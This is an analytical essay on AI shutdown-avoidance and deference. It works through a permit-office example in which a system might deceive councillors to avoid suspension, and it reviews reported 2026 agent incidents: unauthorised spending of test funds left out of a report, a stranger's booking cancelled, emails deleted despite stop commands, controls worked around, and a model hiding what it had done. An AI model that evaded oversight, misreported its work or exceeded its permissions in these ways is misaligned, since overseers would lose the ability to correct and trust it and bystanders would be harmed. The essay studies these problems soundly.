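A more useful test is whether the message depends on the truth. Suppose the system writes to the neighbour that the extension will not shade her window. If it writes this only when a survey of the shadows supports it, the claim gives her a reason to drop her objection. If it writes this whenever doing so would reduce objections, the claim gives her no such reason, even when it is accurate. The chatbot's remark about the weather in New York may have been accurate too, but the failed booking gave the chatbot an incentive to make it. Someone who reads a single conversation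 can easily miss this, because they would need to know whether the chatbot also mentions the weather when bookings succeed.

Accuracy is not enough, though, because a letter containing 37 accurate claims in favour of the extension might omit or bury the one fact that matters to her. What the letter includes would also have to depend on what she needs to know.

Other cases depend on what people have asked for. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. If the assistant has spent months soothing her worries because a relaxed user gives better ratings, her new request is weak evidence of what she wants. If she has simply changed her mind, honest information will not settle which of her two instructions the assistant should follow.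 Therapy raises the opposite difficulty, because it may work through habit and feeling as much as through argument. A patient can agree to that in advance, knowing the method, whereas the neighbour never asked the permit office to change how she feels.

The office could at least check what its letters do by sending a random tenth of neighbours a notice written by its staff instead of the system's letter, and then asking people in both groups how high the wall will be. If readers of the system's letters object less and know the height, the letters have probably settled some mistaken fears. If they object less but think the wall will be lower than planned, the letters have misled them.

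## People who can refuse, as obstacles to a goal

Some people will object whatever the letter says, and a few of them can delay or stop the system's work. In the permit office, an officer can put a hold on a file, which delays one application by a few days. The town council can suspend the whole system, which ends the time savings on every application. A system that maximises days saved therefore gains most from anything that keeps the council from acting.

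The idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on is older than today's AI. Omohundro (2008) argued that, without special precautions, even a robot built only to play chess will resist anyone who tries to turn it off, and will acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he explains that a robot cannot play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is good chess should try to stay on. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised it into *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that a wide range of final goals favour the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, keeping the final goal unchanged and acquiring resources.

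*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint, states the conditions more carefully than these early versions. With those conditions included, the argument has five premises.

1. The goal takes time, and the system has to keep running to reach it.
2. Someone can stop the system or change its goal before then.
3. The system expects such an intervention to lower its score.
4. Some available course makes intervention less likely and costs less than it saves.
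5. Nothing in the objective counts against that course.

If all five conditions hold, a person who can refuse is an obstacle, because weakening the refusal would raise the system's expected score. The argument doesn't require the system to fear death or dislike anyone.

Suppose the permit system would save applicants 50,000 days over a full year, but the council will review it at the end of June and has a one-in-five chance of suspending it then. A suspension would lose the remaining 25,000 days, so the expected loss is 5,000 days and the expected total is 45,000. Anything that makes a suspension less likely raises that total, whether or not it is good for the town.

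### Time, and the power to stop

The first premise does not hold for many uses of AI. A system that sorts one file and then ends has nothing to protect. Clark also excludes goals that a system can hand to someone else, or reach by starting a process that no longer needs it. Those goals are not necessarily safer. If the permit system could issue a whole year's permits in one night, the June review would not threaten its goal, because the permits would already stand. The neighbours would be worse off than under a system that had to take the council into account.

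For the second premise, Clark separates people's capacity to intervene from their propensity to do so. The council has the capacity if it has a working off switch and the authority to use it. Its propensity is the chance that it will intervene, which depends on what councillors know and how well they coordinate. A system can lower the propensity without changing the capacity. Auditors who checked only the switch would find nothing wrong, even if no councillor had read a complaint for years.

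### Whether an intervention lowers the score

The best-known formal result on the third premise is a 2021 theorem by Turner, Smith, Shah, Critch and Tadepalli, which Clark summarises. It concerns optimal policies, which are rules for acting that collect as much reward as the environment allows. The paper defines power as the average value a system could attain from a given state, over a range of possible goals. The theorem shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the system down have those symmetries.

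"Most" here means most of the ways to rearrange a reward function's values among the possible outcomes, not most of the goals that a developer would choose. Suppose there are four final outcomes, one in which the system is off and three in which it stays on and brings about different states of the world. Four different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 ways. Being off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and staying on is optimal in the other 18. With one outcome in which the system is off and 99 that require it to stay on, staying on would be optimal for 99% of the arrangements.

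The count is correct, but developers don't choose a system's goal by shuffling rewards. If they reliably produced one of the 6 arrangements, the other 18 would not matter. The theorem also doesn't establish what is optimal for any particular reward function, so the council cannot use it to determine whether its own system has a reason to avoid the June review. In later work that Clark mentions, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) argue that a system with a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to real systems, but it assumes that training gives the system such a goal.

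Even with randomly chosen goals, an agent's tendency to avoid being switched off may be weak. *Instrumental Divergence*, by Gallow, uses decision theory to study an agent with randomly selected desires. Gallow finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping the same desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The first and third can conflict, because plans that begin by gaining power are more numerous, and so more likely to include the best plan, but also tend to leave more to chance. In an online discussion of his draft, he said he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

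Staying on can give a system more plans to choose from, but uncertainty about their outcomes can reduce that advantage. Suppose that being off leads to one certain outcome, while staying on allows two plans, each a coin toss between two outcomes, and that every outcome has an independent random value between 0 and 1. If each plan led to one certain outcome instead, staying on would be best two times in three. But a coin-toss plan is worth the average of its two outcomes, and averages are less often extreme, so staying on is best only 62% of the time. If each plan depended on a great many outcomes, the figure would fall to almost 50%.

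Gallow finds no bias towards self-preservation as such. He concludes, in a passage Clark quotes, that we should not think an agent with random goals more likely than not to make choices that promote its own survival. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that this result assumes we know nothing about the system's goals. We do know that the permit system's score counts days saved up to December, so a suspension in June lowers it, even if a suspension would rarely hinder a system with random goals. Clark makes the same reply in general terms, but concedes to Gallow that we cannot predict what a system will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

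*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) says that a chess robot would resist learning to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to resist changes to its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to take the means to a goal it has. One reply in the online discussion of the paper is that developers may well build systems that judge future states by the systems' present values. Such a system would count a change of goal as a loss as soon as it considered the change. If the council announced in January that in June it would switch the measure to appeals, a system planning for days saved over the whole year would already count the switch as a loss in January.

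It is also unclear what it means to "promote" a goal. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of this, and finds two existing accounts inadequate for the purpose. The five premises use the simplest account, that an action promotes a goal if it raises the expected score. This suits software with a numerical target better than it suits a language model that receives a paragraph of instructions.

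Turner himself has raised a more practical doubt, arguing that reward is not what trained systems optimise. Developers use reward during training to make some behaviour more likely, and the resulting model may follow habits that earned reward without pursuing reward or anything like it. We can then infer little about the model from a theorem about optimal policies. Even if Turner is right, trained systems are not necessarily safe. A model could develop a habit of pushing past interruptions because this often worked in training, without estimating what it might lose from an intervention.

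A developer could also try to make the third premise false. Clark's argument assumes *complete* preferences, meaning that for any two outcomes the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a system with incomplete preferences. A permit system designed this way would prefer saving 50,000 days to saving 45,000 if it ran all year in both cases, but it would have no preference between running all year and stopping in June.

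Such a gap differs from indifference. If the system were indifferent between the two, saving one extra day in the full year would make it prefer to avoid the suspension. With a gap, a small improvement on either side does not create a preference, so the system has no reason to give anything up to change the council's decision. Clark accepts that his argument does not apply to a system with such gaps. Thornley has also proved that agents meeting certain mild conditions will often try to prevent or cause a shutdown even when they must sacrifice something to do it, so designers have to build the gaps in.

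Clark's most important concession is that his argument covers only a system that gives interventions no *corrective value*. An intervention can have such value by providing information about what people want or by catching a mistake the system would otherwise make. Catching mistakes matters even to a system that is certain of its goal. If the permit system sometimes misreads dates and the council's review finds these errors, the review may save more days than the system can expect to lose to suspension. In that case the expected loss from intervention is negative, and a system that maximises days saved has a reason to keep the review.

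Given this concession, the argument would often not apply to a system that accurately estimates its own mistakes. It still applies to systems that have no use for correction, systems whose mistakes do not lower the score, and systems that wrongly treat their own competence as settled.

### Whether avoiding people is worth the cost

One objection to the fourth premise is that a program cannot use an option outside the space it searches. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) argues that it makes no sense for a chess program to leave the board, however much computing power it has, because its goals have meaning only for the moves its designers defined. This is a fair reply to the chess example, but it is much weaker for an agent that can write and run its own programs, send messages and use websites, because its designers never listed its possible actions.

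Having an option does not make it worth taking. Clark calculates the net gain from an attempt to avoid intervention as

R = qΔ − c − p(d′ − d)

Here d is the expected loss if the system accepts the risk of intervention. An attempt incurs a loss of c. It succeeds with probability q, which reduces d by Δ. With probability p it provokes an intervention instead, and the loss is then d′.

Suppose the permit system can send councillors a briefing that leaves out the complaints. Preparing it reduces the savings by 100 days. Half the time, the briefing works and halves the chance of a suspension, which recovers 2,500 days of the 5,000-day expected loss. If the councillors discover the omission, they suspend the system early and the town loses 30,000 days of savings, 25,000 more than the expected loss without the briefing. If the chance of discovery is p, the expected net gain is 1,150 − 25,000p days,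 so the briefing raises the expected score only if p is below 4.6%.

If the council had only a one-in-fifty chance of suspending the system, the briefing would benefit the system only if the chance of discovery were below one in a thousand. Clark notes that the incentive is weakest where people already have little reason to intervene. The system can also reduce the chance of suspension honestly, by working well enough that councillors who know all the facts decide to leave it alone. Clark calls this *trust*, and uses *capture* for cases where the system weakens what people know or can do. Trust and capture may result in the same chance of suspension.

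*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but suggests that it may not predict much. If we don't know an agent's final goals, we can't always tell which of its options would bring it more power. The claim predicts more for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. Such an agent would have less to fear from discovery, whereas the risk of discovery makes the briefing a bad bet for the permit system.

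A developer would naturally hope to stop the argument at the fifth premise, by giving the system a goal that includes people's welfare. Cappelen and colleagues mention that states seek power without destroying every rival, perhaps because states give some weight to people elsewhere. Clark agrees that a correctly specified welfare goal rules out getting rid of people, but argues that it may not protect people's power to refuse.

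His reason is that the people who can intervene are far fewer than the people whose welfare counts. Suppose the system maximises the total welfare of the town's 10,000 residents, and each resident's welfare is 1. If misleading five councillors lowers the welfare of each by 0.5, the total falls by 2.5, or 0.025%. The deception therefore raises the score if the quicker permits it brings add more than 2.5 to the town's welfare.

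The result changes if the goal counts the loss more widely. If every resident is 1% worse off because nobody can effectively challenge the system, the loss from deceiving the councillors is 100 instead of 2.5. A rule that forbids deceiving councillors, whatever the benefit, also changes the result. Clark accepts both exceptions. He states his result only as a general formula, without worked figures, because the ranges behind such figures would be the least defended part of his argument. His point is still useful to developers, because a welfare score built from things that are easy to measure will probably include waiting times and leave out whether the council can still refuse.

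### What agents have done

If the argument is right, a system will specifically act to make human intervention less likely. Exceeding one's permission is more common but is weaker evidence for the argument, since careless people do it too.

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents contains both kinds. In 25, the agent went beyond its task and deceived someone, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. This counts against the idea that the agents were systematically trying to escape control.

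METR took 18 of the 44 cases from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting after a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its models and 3 from an OpenAI post, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI probably reflects what each company publishes more than how its models behave. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, so the cases are closer to ordinary work than many laboratory results. It also warns that companies may have missed or withheld worse incidents. An AI model scored the severity of each case within broad categories, so small differences between scores mean little.

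OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a fuller account of one model, which the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the user had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public project it was working on had instructions that called for a submission on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the project's instructions and got past the restriction that should have stopped it. In another case, it worked around a control that had blocked it, and openly stated in its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was doing so.

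A model trying to avoid user intervention would probably not have announced its plans. OpenAI then paused access to the model, and the company's account mentions no attempt by the model to prevent this. OpenAI retrained the model, gave users more control, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small number of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. All these findings come from OpenAI, which makes the model.

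A later OpenAI report describes an agent that spent someone else's tokens without giving the owner a chance to refuse. The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026) reports that on 26 June an internal research model had to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency, which required a small payment on a test network, in tokens with no real-world value. Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had supplied no funds and given no permission to spend from any account the model found.

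In its recorded reasoning, the OpenAI agent first raised the question of ethics, then concluded that the tokens were effectively abandoned and worthless, and went ahead (Tom's Guide, *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*). OpenAI's diagnosis is that a model can substitute its judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission. The agent may have been right about the harm. But a permit system that correctly predicted that a neighbour would not mind an extension would still have taken the decision away from her, and its next prediction might be wrong.

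The model's final report left out where the money came from, and OpenAI did not discover the incident until 25 September. Engadget describes the omission as hiding the act, which would fit the fourth premise. An agent that thought the matter settled might also leave it out of a summary. The omission delayed any intervention by three months, but this does not show that it was meant to cause the delay.

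In the gym case, the obstacle was a stranger ahead of the user on a waiting list. Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins reported it for ABC News in Australia on 10 August 2026. A man called Andrew had an AI assistant book his gym classes. He was fourth on a waiting list, and the assistant cancelled the place of the stranger who was first, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to reverse the cancellation, but it could not.

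Accounts differ on whether Andrew asked the agent to move him up the gym waitlist before it removed anyone. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says he did. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist* says the ABC reported that the first cancellation came before he asked. The Next Web also reports security researcher Florian Roth's view that Andrew had invited the conduct by asking for something the gym did not offer. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) called the removal an unintended way of doing what the user had requested, and said he had not explicitly approved it.

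There are reasons to be cautious about the story. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* notes that Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, that many readers doubted him for that reason, and that nobody has specified the exact model. If the reports are right, the agent removed a stranger who stood in the way of the goal but did not treat its own user as an obstacle. It told him what it had done, tried to obey when he objected, and later waited for his approval before emailing the software company about the fault.

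*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes another case, in which a researcher at Meta asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it carried on until she ended the process by hand. An agent that treated her as an obstacle would have had the same effect. But this agent had lost her instruction to wait from its memory, and the record would look the same whether it ignored her stop commands or seldom checked for new messages.

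The closest match to the prediction comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anadolu reports that in the most serious case the institute described in August, Anthropic's Mythos model deceived people outside a test and then tried to hide what it had done. The Next Web reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions in 122 test runs. Unlike METR's catalogue, this count includes the total number of runs, but because the runs were tests, it does not estimate how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

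### Asking and assuming

In several of these cases, one question to the right person would have been enough. The user could have said whether Slack or GitHub took priority, and OpenAI could have supplied a few test tokens. The wallet model considered whether it could use the funds but did not check with anyone.

An agent may fail to ask because it has no accepted way to do so. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5 cheated far less once it could hand the problem to a person. OpenAI's observation about its long-running model suggests another cause, which is that the persistence that lets a model solve hard problems also makes it less likely to ask questions. Training models for longer tasks may therefore make them ask less often.

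Telling an agent when to ask can help. The Next Web reports that the journalist Graham Barlow now adds a line to every prompt telling agents to use only the options open to an ordinary user and to take no irreversible action without asking. That line would have covered the gym case, but not that of the Meta researcher, whose agent lost just such an instruction. Huang argues for putting these limits in the systems around the agent, because a limit that exists only in the conversation can be lost along with it.

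A test of whether agents ask for permission would have to count unnecessary requests as well as missing ones. An agent that asked before every step would never assume permission, but its user would soon approve every request without reading it.

### Other explanations for the same conduct

Most of these incidents have simpler explanations than a system protecting its goal from people.

| Explanation | Cases it fits | Cases it does not fit |
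|---|---|---|
| The agent lost an instruction | The email inbox | The wallet, where the model considered whether it could use the funds |
| Its authority was unclear | The conflicting instructions about Slack and GitHub; perhaps the gym | The control that the long-running model knowingly worked around |
| It treated the situation as a game or test | The attack on Hugging Face; perhaps the wallet | The gym and the inbox, which were in ordinary use |
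| It had learned to persist | The long-running model; the wallet | The email inbox, where nothing had blocked the agent |
| It acted to avoid intervention | Perhaps Mythos hiding its tracks | The gym, where the agent reported its own conduct |

OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them following the rules for longer. Better memory would probably not help much if a system's main motive were to escape control.

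Unclear authority explains why reasonable observers disagree about some cases. Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* notes that the wallet model had permission to publish new contracts if it could find no existing ones. OpenAI had therefore approved a step that cost money but had not supplied any. Huang sees a general pattern in which people authorise a task but the software checks only single operations, so nobody approves their combined outcome. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Anadolu that agents can misread the context and are not trying to be malicious. But clearer wording would not have prevented another case Huang describes, in which Replit's coding agent deleted records although its user had written the key limits in capital letters.

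The setting can also suggest misconduct to an agent. *The Hugging Face Incident* points out that OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test, which naturally suggests hacking, with some of the usual guardrails turned off by OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty OpenAI agent willingly stole crypto from an account it didn't own* guesses that the wallet model knew it was in a test environment and did not realize it was doing wrong. Test settings cannot explain all the misconduct, because METR believes that most of the 24 incidents it took from public documents happened in real use.

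Learned persistence is the broadest explanation. Training that scores only finished tasks favours shortcuts over stopping to report a problem, so a model could work around a control or use an account without permission without having any goal beyond the current task. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), saw no sign in the Hugging Face incident of a model pretending to pursue one goal while pursuing another. But persistence does not explain why OpenAI's long-running model also looked around computers that it had no good reason to enter.

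An experiment could distinguish persistence from the conduct that the five premises describe. Researchers could give an agent the same task many times, sometimes with a person who refuses a step and sometimes with a technical fault that blocks the same step for as long. An agent that had only learned to persist would work around both about equally often. An agent that acted to avoid intervention would also take precautions before anyone refused, such as leaving things out of its reports, and would do so more when the reader could stop the task. The first result would still be a problem for the officer with a hold on a file, because the agent would treat her refusal like any other fault.

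## When a system gains by waiting for people

Suppose a system's goal is whatever is best for the town, and it is unsure whether a particular permit would serve that goal. An officer's refusal is then evidence about the permit, and may be worth waiting for. If the system could learn nothing from her refusal, her hold on the file would be only a delay. *Deference* means leaving a decision to a person, or waiting for that person's judgement, when the system could act alone. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) work out when a system gains by deferring in *The Off-Switch Game*.

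The game has two players, a robot and a human, and the robot moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the human, or switch itself off. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both players receive the action's value to the human, but the robot does not know that value.

### What asking is worth

Suppose the system must decide whether to permit an extension. There is an 80% chance that the permit is worth 10 to the town, and a 20% chance that it is worth −20 because the extension would flood the cellar next door. The office scores this system on value to the town, not on waiting time.

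- Issuing the permit at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- Dropping the application is worth 0.
- Asking an officer who always judges correctly is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Now suppose the officer makes mistakes at rate e, refusing good permits as often as she allows bad ones, and that waiting for her costs c. Asking is then worth

0.8 × 10(1 − e) − 0.2 × 20e − c = 8 − 12e − c

Asking the officer is better than issuing the permit at once if 12e + c is less than 4. If the wait causes no loss, asking is better as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time. If she is wrong one time in ten, asking is better as long as the loss from waiting is less than 2.8.

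If the officer decides by tossing a coin, e is 0.5 and asking is worth 2 − c, which is always worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such an interruption to a lightning strike, which has nothing to do with whether the robot's action is good. If she approves everything without reading it, the only harm is the wait, so asking is worth only 4 − c.

In the paper's own model of human error, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A person allows an action of value V with probability 1/(1 + exp(−V/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 5, the officer refuses 12% of good permits and allows 2% of bad ones. Asking her is then worth about 7 before subtracting the loss from waiting.

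### How certainty removes the gain

If the system puts the chance of a good permit at p instead of 80%, asking improves on acting at once by

20(1 − p)(1 − e) − 10pe − c

The first term is the harm the officer prevents by stopping bad permits, and the second is the benefit lost when she refuses good ones. As p rises, the first term shrinks and the second grows.

| Chance of a good permit, p | Value of acting at once | Gain from asking an officer who is never wrong | Gain from asking an officer who is wrong 5% of the time |
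|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 3.4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 1 | 0.48 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0.2 | −0.31 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −0.5 |

These gains do not include the value lost by waiting. When the system is certain that the permit is good, asking is worth 10(1 − e) − c and acting is worth 10, so asking can only reduce the expected value, because people's deliberation no longer gives the system useful information. The calculation uses the system's own estimate of p, so the result is the same when its certainty is mistaken.

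A system that minimises the average number of days is certain in this sense. Every objection period it skips saves 50 days, whatever the neighbours write. For the result of the off-switch game to help the office, it would have to replace its fixed measure with a goal that the system treats as uncertain. The system can be uncertain about facts as well as about what people want. Even if it knew exactly how much the town dislikes flooding, it might still gain by asking the neighbour whose cellar floods.

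Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a system whose beliefs about an action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Before any cost of waiting, its gain from deferring is

σ²S − |μ|P

S is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and P is the probability that she overrules the system's best guess. As the variance shrinks to zero, the first term disappears, so the system gains nothing by deferring. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a robot dealing with a person of limited rationality will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, as the example of the officer with the coin shows.

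Developers cannot solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but achieve less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a permit system that put every garden shed at 80% would ask about all of them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off.

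### Why deference may not last

A system that learns from people's answers will gradually have less reason to ask. Suppose it starts by treating every possible rate of good permits, among permits of a certain kind, as equally likely. If an officer who never errs approves 98 in a row, the system will estimate a 99% chance that the next one is good. Asking her again is then worth at most 0.2.

If she read the files, this is reasonable as far as results go. But if she approved them all unread, her answers contain no information about the permits. A system that assumes she reads them still reaches 99% after the same 98 approvals. It then stops asking, so it loses the chance to find out it was wrong.

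Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the human's decision is the only source of information about the objective. If there are other sources, the robot might do better to disable its off switch, gather information from them, and decide for itself.

Even a small chance of a wrong answer can make a confident system act without asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of an assistant called Rob that is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob assigns equal probability to every value from −10 to 90 that the booking could have for her, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer always reflects what she wants, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so booking without asking is worth more once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice's answer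 might be wrong because Rob misheard it, or because she was lying or deceiving herself.

Neth also distinguishes learning from deferring. Rob would lose nothing by hearing Alice's answer if he could then ignore it. In the permit example, a system free to overrule the officer could consult her on every file and still make every decision itself. It would issue the permit despite her refusal whenever her error rate exceeded one third.

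A system may be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that when a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Neth accepts that Rob's choice can be reasonable if his initial beliefs are. But the game was meant to make systems safe without anyone having to specify people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the system's initial beliefs about those preferences, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

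Neth's other objection concerns the theory of rational choice. The game's result resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may reasonably refuse free information, because evidence can be misleading. An agent that is unsure whether it will revise its beliefs correctly may also reasonably refuse it, and in many realistic problems exact revision is too demanding for any computer.

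These objections show that no general proof guarantees deference. They are less informative about how often a system would fail to defer, although Neth argues that misleading answers are common and that one failure could be irreversible. Neth also grants that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to such decision rules.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines programming errors in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In its example, a system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. One time in ten, a programmer's sign error makes the system value the −50 outcome at +54. In that case, the system prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the human, because both 2 and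 54 are more than 1.

The sign error and the bad case occur together 5% of the time, and the human loses 2.5 on average as a result. She gains at most 2 in any other case, so she expects a loss whatever she does. An off switch does not help if the system decides whether to obey it, because the faulty system expects to gain by carrying on. The system is uncertain about her wishes, but that uncertainty does not include the possibility of the sign error.

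Carey also finds a gap in a safeguard proposed by Milli and colleagues. Under this safeguard, the system follows people's instructions for a trial period while predicting what they will choose, and defers to them permanently if it predicts badly. Suppose the permit software stores "refuse" and "return for more information" under one code, which it always carries out as a return. It will predict the officer's choices perfectly during the trial, then return applications she would have refused.

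### Stopping when results get worse

The office could keep the average number of days as its measure and switch the system off when it starts to make the town worse off. Neth considers this plausible for public policy, because people only have to know whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. But they also have to know soon enough. If the system cuts one day a week from the objection period, and the harm from a bad permit takes a year to appear, the whole period is gone after 50 weeks, before the office has seen any of the harm.

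People must also identify the cause. Cellars may flood because the winter was wet, and a mild winter may keep them dry even when permits were issued carelessly. Somebody must also be willing to stop a system that is meeting its target, and the law or the organisation may make stopping it difficult.

The record from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o update was plain from the model's replies, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. But it took three months to discover the research model's unauthorised spending, which the model had left out of its report. Whether a system will let people stop it is a separate question. Neth cites some evidence from 2025 that language models resist shutdown, but says it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

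Developers can also limit a system in advance instead of watching for a decline. Two common techniques are keeping the system close to an earlier version and ending its learning early. Marklund and colleagues interpret both as restricting how much the system learns about its environment. Neither depends on anyone noticing harm while the system runs, but both reduce what it can achieve, and somebody has to decide how tight the limit should be.

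### Revising the measure

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a system that people review at regular intervals. At each review, people see what has happened so far and either choose a proxy objective for the next interval or switch the system off. These reviews guarantee nothing in the worst case, because the system could raise its score by a tiny amount by destroying a great deal of a feature that the proxy omits. People can therefore be certain of avoiding a loss only by switching the system off immediately.

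They therefore assume an *efficient* system, which reduces omitted features only as far as it must to raise the score. People can then build the proxy from the features with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the gain in true value per extra unit of resources.

In the earlier example where speed and deliberation draw on the same resources, suppose the system has reached a speed of 4 and a deliberation quality of 2. People value a small increase in either equally, but increasing speed uses four times the resources, so deliberation is four times as sensitive. The reviewers should now score deliberation instead of speed. Both features eventually reach 3.32, the best possible state, and if the system goes past that point, the reviewers can switch back.

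The guarantee holds only near the state people last reviewed. If the system could move within a single interval from the best state to the one with no deliberation, the true value would fall from 6.64 to 4.25 before anyone could respond.

Neth objects that the method requires people to measure every feature and how much each one matters, and that they adopted a proxy because they could not do this. Scoring the system on several proxies at once helps, but the proxies may all omit the same thing.

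Developers already revise their measures, as Xiaomi and the Avalon-M1 project did when they fixed their training environments. The faults they repaired left clear signs, such as a reference solution that the agent should not have been able to read. Marklund and colleagues agree that developers can usually patch a particular failure once they have identified it, but worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. If a neighbour never learned of a plan, the office's records would not show it, so a reviewer would have to ask her.

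### Making deliberation part of the objective

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose that a system should choose among asking for clarification, requesting confirmation and referring a decision to a person, just as it chooses among answers. It would first work out which objectives apply in the situation. Some would be constraints that no gain elsewhere can offset, so a useful answer could not make up for a breach of privacy. The proposal gives deliberation a proper place in the decision, but the system still has to recognise when it needs a person, and an overconfident system is likely to fail to do so.

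A simpler approach is to add a bonus of b points for every consultation. In the permit example, asking then scores better than acting whenever 12e + c is less than 4 + b. With a bonus of 10, the system gains by asking the officer who tosses a coin if waiting loses it fewer than 8 points. The number of consultations has become a new proxy, and it doesn't measure whether anybody thought about the answer.

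The easiest way to raise this score is to ask more questions. Suppose the officer has 480 minutes a day for 40 files, or 12 minutes each. If the system asks five questions about every file, she has 2.4 minutes for each question. If her error rate then rises from 5% to 40%, the value of asking her falls from 7.4 to 3.2, before subtracting anything for the wait. That is less than the 4 points the system would get without asking.

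Other ways of scoring deliberation can also be exploited. If the office rewarded the system each time an officer improved a plan, the system could gain by submitting plans with obvious faults. The office could instead give a random sample of files to a second officer with plenty of time and compare the two decisions. This would be harder to exploit, but it would cost more and rely on the second officer's deliberation.

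In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5 cheated far less once it could hand a task to a person. This supports Zhou and colleagues' proposal to treat a request for help as a legitimate action, but it is not evidence for rewarding a system for each question it asks.

### Requiring permission

A fixed rule that no permit is valid without an officer's approval does not depend on the system's estimate of p, so it can protect against misplaced confidence. Suppose the system puts the chance of a good permit at 99%, and the officer is wrong 5% of the time. Ignoring any loss from waiting, the rule loses 0.31 per permit if the true chance is 99% and gains 3.4 if it is 80%. The rule is then worthwhile if there is more than about an 8% chance that the true figure is 80% rather than 99%. If each wait reduces the payoff by 0.5, that threshold rises to about 22%.

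This suggests requiring permission where mistakes are expensive or irreversible, but not for small projects such as garden sheds. Requiring permission helps only if the officer keeps reading the files. If the rule covers so many that she approves them all automatically, the town gets no benefit from the delay.

In Carey's example, if the designers force the system to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any system that disobeys, so she gains 0.9 on average instead of losing. But if the faulty system can take a route on which the switch does not work, she again expects to lose.

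Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't reliably prevent this. If the reward is too large, even a system without faults will shut itself down and do no useful work. If the reward exactly matches what the system would otherwise have received, the system accepts the switch when avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids it when it can gain slightly, for example by reusing the switch's parts. Carey recommends a small, separately checked module that can override the system even when the rest of its software is wrong, together with a system that has no reason to remove the module.

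A rule also has to cover every way the system can reach the result. Requiring approval for permits does not stop the system from writing dull notices or moving applications into a category that needs no permit.

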